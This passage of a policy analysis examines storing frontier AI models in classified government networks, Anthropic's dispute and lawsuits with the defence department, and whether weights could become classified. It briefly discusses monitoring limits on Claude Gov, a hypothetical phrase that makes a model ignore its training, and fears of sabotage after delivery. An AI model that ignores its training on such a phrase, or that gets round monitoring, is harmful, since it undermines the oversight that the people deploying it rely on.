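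A developer that only wants to store an unreleased model has the best chance of keeping its encryption keys, because an agency that doesn't rely on the model would have less reason to object. But developers usually get into a classified region because an agency needs their model.

### What the air gap does to a developer's safeguards

Anthropic's lawsuit against the defence department produced the clearest public account of how a developer's safeguards work on government systems. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs filters that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and binds customers to a usage policy.

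A model keeps its trained behaviour wherever its weights are hosted. Claude Gov reduces the filters to a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy still applies to the defence department's work, but only as a contract, because Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing the policy.

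AWS's promise not to share agencies' queries with developers has the same effect in its Top Secret service. AWS launched the service with Guardrails, its tool for filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but customers set those filters themselves. The agency can therefore watch for misuse, but the developer can't. This is reassuring to an agency worried about leaks, but much less so to anyone worried that the agency itself will misuse the model.

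Claude's weights don't change after Anthropic delivers them, so each update requires training a new model and replacing the old one, which adds to the delay caused by the air gap. The cloud provider and the department test each new model before approving it for operations.

A developer can't withdraw a faulty model either. If Anthropic discovered a phrase that made Claude ignore its training, it could block the phrase on its public service within hours or stop serving the model. On the department's systems, it could only send a warning, and the department could keep using the faulty model until a replacement passed testing, or indefinitely.

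The same limits protect the customer if a spy breaks into Anthropic's offices. The spy couldn't change a model already in the region, and would have to get a corrupted replacement past two sets of tests. Lin's account rests largely on Anthropic's own declarations, but the government had strong reason to contradict them and offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model.

### Contract terms for classified use

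A developer without technical control has to rely on its contract. In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the defence department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

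The eight companies that agreed in May to put AI on classified networks presumably accepted that clause. The department's announcement, as Edwards describes it, covers "authorized operational use". It doesn't mention the developers' filters or any right for their engineers to stay with the models.

OpenAI may have kept some kind of filter. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed a "safety layer" that OpenAI had allegedly agreed with the department as "safety theater". Anthropic had just lost its defence business to OpenAI, so he wasn't a neutral judge. If the department can turn off a filter inside the region, the filter gives the developer little more control than a usage policy does.

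Under an "any lawful use" clause, the department's own lawyers decide first what is lawful, on systems the developer can't see. Amodei objected that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A use could then be legal only because Congress had never considered it. The department replied that a company shouldn't fill that gap with its terms of service.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the government

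The defence department knew about Anthropic's restrictions long before it objected to them. DCSA had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

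Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. He described this as demanding an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond its usage policy. Michael's worry was still understandable, because officials would not want to have to call a supplier during a battle.

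On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the defence department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

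Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | National security procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
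| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | The department had reason to fear that Anthropic would restrict what Claude could do |

The D.C. Circuit cited the Iran war as a reason for its April decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of having a court manage the military's AI supply. MeriTalk reported that the two early rulings left Anthropic shut out of defence contracts but free to work with other agencies. Contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.

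Meanwhile, parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. By April the NSA, which belongs to the defence department, had begun to use it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that on 12 June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a related model for general use. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to be sure of complying.

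Less than two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency using a model in a classified region may therefore not have the final say over it, because an order from higher up can take the model away from the agency as well as from the developer.

The final rulings differed on what makes a supplier dangerous. Lin held that the law she was applying concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the test under the other law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent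 that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. The update argument is weak, at least for an isolated system where the government tests every replacement. The training argument is stronger, because tests might miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to every developer, and the government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

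On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. For now, Lin's ruling protects Anthropic under one law, but the designation stands under the other, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' defence work.

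### Dependence in both directions

The government couldn't stop using Claude quickly. Trump and Hegseth had just called Anthropic a danger, but both demanded up to six more months of service from it. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, says the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A government lawyer told Lin's court that the department intended to finish removing them by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. If it met that date, the removal took about seven months. Michael said in November that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", which may not rule out other uses.

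A copy of a model inside a classified region keeps working when its developer is out of favour, but it doesn't improve. The government therefore depends on developers mainly for newer models, and can reduce that dependence by using several suppliers, as the department now does.

Anthropic depended on the government for much less of its business than their public dispute might suggest. It estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model. But the company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and its wider government business was also growing. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports a 27 October deal that gives federal, state and local agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude.

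Anthropic could refuse partly because it had its own copies of the weights on other servers. A developer whose only copy was in a classified region would have risked its research and its next product by defying Hegseth's deadline. Officials could have suspended the system's authorization or the clearances of the people who ran it, and the developer would have had to go to court to get its own model back. Anthropic waited almost six months for its main ruling in San Francisco and more than six in Washington. The government might never have threatened the weights, and there is no sign that it tried to take Anthropic's.

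### Whether weights could become classified

The government can't normally classify a model just because it is dangerous. The presidential order on classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. A model that a company trains with its own money on public data probably falls outside the order, even if the company rents space in an accredited building, since a lease doesn't have to give the government authority over who may see the weights. A developer that trained a model under a government contract at a government-owned site, like those Nevo proposes, would be in a weaker position, because officials could argue that it had produced the model for the government.

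Nuclear weapons information is the main exception. The government reads the Atomic Energy Act to mean that Restricted Data is secret from the start, whoever produces it. A model trained entirely on public text might learn enough physics to design a weapon, and officials could then claim that its weights contained Restricted Data. No public case has tested such a claim.

Weights would most likely become classified through training on classified data. If an agency trained a copy of a model further on secret reports, the copy would be as secret as the reports. Models memorize some of their training data, and no test can prove that a clever user couldn't extract a secret, so an official would have little reason to release the copy. The developer's original would be unaffected because it is a separate file. Ordinary use wouldn't make weights classified either, because answering questions doesn't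 change the weights of a deployed model like Claude.

Even unclassified weights could be hard to take out of a classified region. An official has to be satisfied that the departing file contains no secrets, and nobody can read through terabytes of numbers to check. If a developer only stored a model there, it can solve this by computing a cryptographic hash before the weights go in. The hash is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file, so if it still matches when the weights come out, nobody has added anything. Officials would have to accept this method in advance, and it wouldn't work for a model the developer trained or modified inside the region, because there would be no earlier fingerprint to match.

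If a model's weights were classified, its developer couldn't use them to serve foreign customers, except perhaps allied governments with which the United States shares such information. Keeping the model out of a classified region doesn't guarantee foreign customers access either. Fable 5 was a commercial product on commercial servers, and the government still cut off foreigners' access to it with a letter, the June directive.

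### The case for government involvement

RAND and the SL5 Task Force think that developers may need the government's help with security. The government can investigate an employee's foreign contacts and warn a developer about a spy service's plans, which no company can do well alone. Government vetting can fail, as Snowden's case shows, but a developer's own checks would be weaker.

Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, made a different argument after the April ruling. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Hegseth made a similar argument when he accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs an AI company.

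Amodei accepted part of this, writing in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he maintained that a supplier may decline to sell for uses it considers unsafe. Lin held that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it. A company's refusal is a real constraint on a government only if competitors refuse too, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns.

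Government custody also brings some legal accountability. Cleared investigators can examine classified systems, as the House Intelligence Committee did after Snowden's leaks and an Air Force inspector general did after Teixeira's. But those inquiries came after the damage, and agencies investigate leaks of their secrets more readily than abuses of their tools. Outsiders fared better in Anthropic's case because the company could sue in open court and almost all of the evidence was unclassified. A lawsuit over what an agency did with a model on a Top Secret network would be much harder to bring.

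### The case against government custody

In a court filing on 20 October, seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice, warned that the D.C. Circuit's ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They added that developers would stop building safeguards if each one risked a designation. Several of the signatories served in Democratic administrations, but the group included officials from both parties.

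Hegseth put this pressure on Anthropic through procurement law and public threats, without holding the only copy of its weights, so staying out of a classified region wouldn't have protected the company. But exclusive custody would give the government much more leverage. Unfortunately, exclusivity is also what makes the region worth using for security. If a developer keeps an independent copy to protect itself from its own government, a foreign government could try to steal that copy.

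Amodei's larger worry is concentrated power. In a January 2026 essay, he called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A government that held the most capable model behind an air gap, with no developer watching its use, would need fewer people to cooperate with an abuse. Hegseth made the reverse charge, writing that "unelected tech executives" shouldn't decide the fate of the armed forces. Both worries are reasonable, which suggests that neither side should hold all four kinds of control, although splitting them lets each side block the other.

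RUSI is more concerned about secrecy. An executive order in early June invited developers to show the government their most capable models before anyone else, but the threshold for which models qualify is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, whose powers to evaluate models come from a published law. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

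A government may have good reasons to keep a threshold secret, since publishing it could show an adversary which capabilities the government fears, but that doesn't justify keeping the whole procedure secret. According to RUSI, outside testers need more access as models improve. A classified region reduces their access, because anyone examining the model there needs a clearance and an agency's permission. A developer could ease this problem by letting outside researchers test the model before moving it into the region, or by arranging clearances for a few of them.

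RUSI proposes a shared standard for access to models, so that each company doesn't have to negotiate alone. It acknowledges that a standard wouldn't remove the pressure on companies, but thinks it could make that pressure easier to resist. For classified regions, such a standard might specify who holds the keys and how a developer gets its weights back. It would have to do so before a dispute arises, while both sides still want an agreement.

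### Government plans since October 2026

As far as is publicly known, no agency announced a plan between October and late November 2026 to take custody of private developers' frontier models. The October deal for Claude covers sensitive but unclassified work, and agencies get access through Anthropic, resellers and the large cloud platforms.

Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead federal AI policy, but no public proposal to store weights has accompanied it. The June executive order points towards early access. Officials could test a new model on the developer's own servers. The government would then learn what the model can do, but the weights would stay there, with whatever protection the developer had given them.
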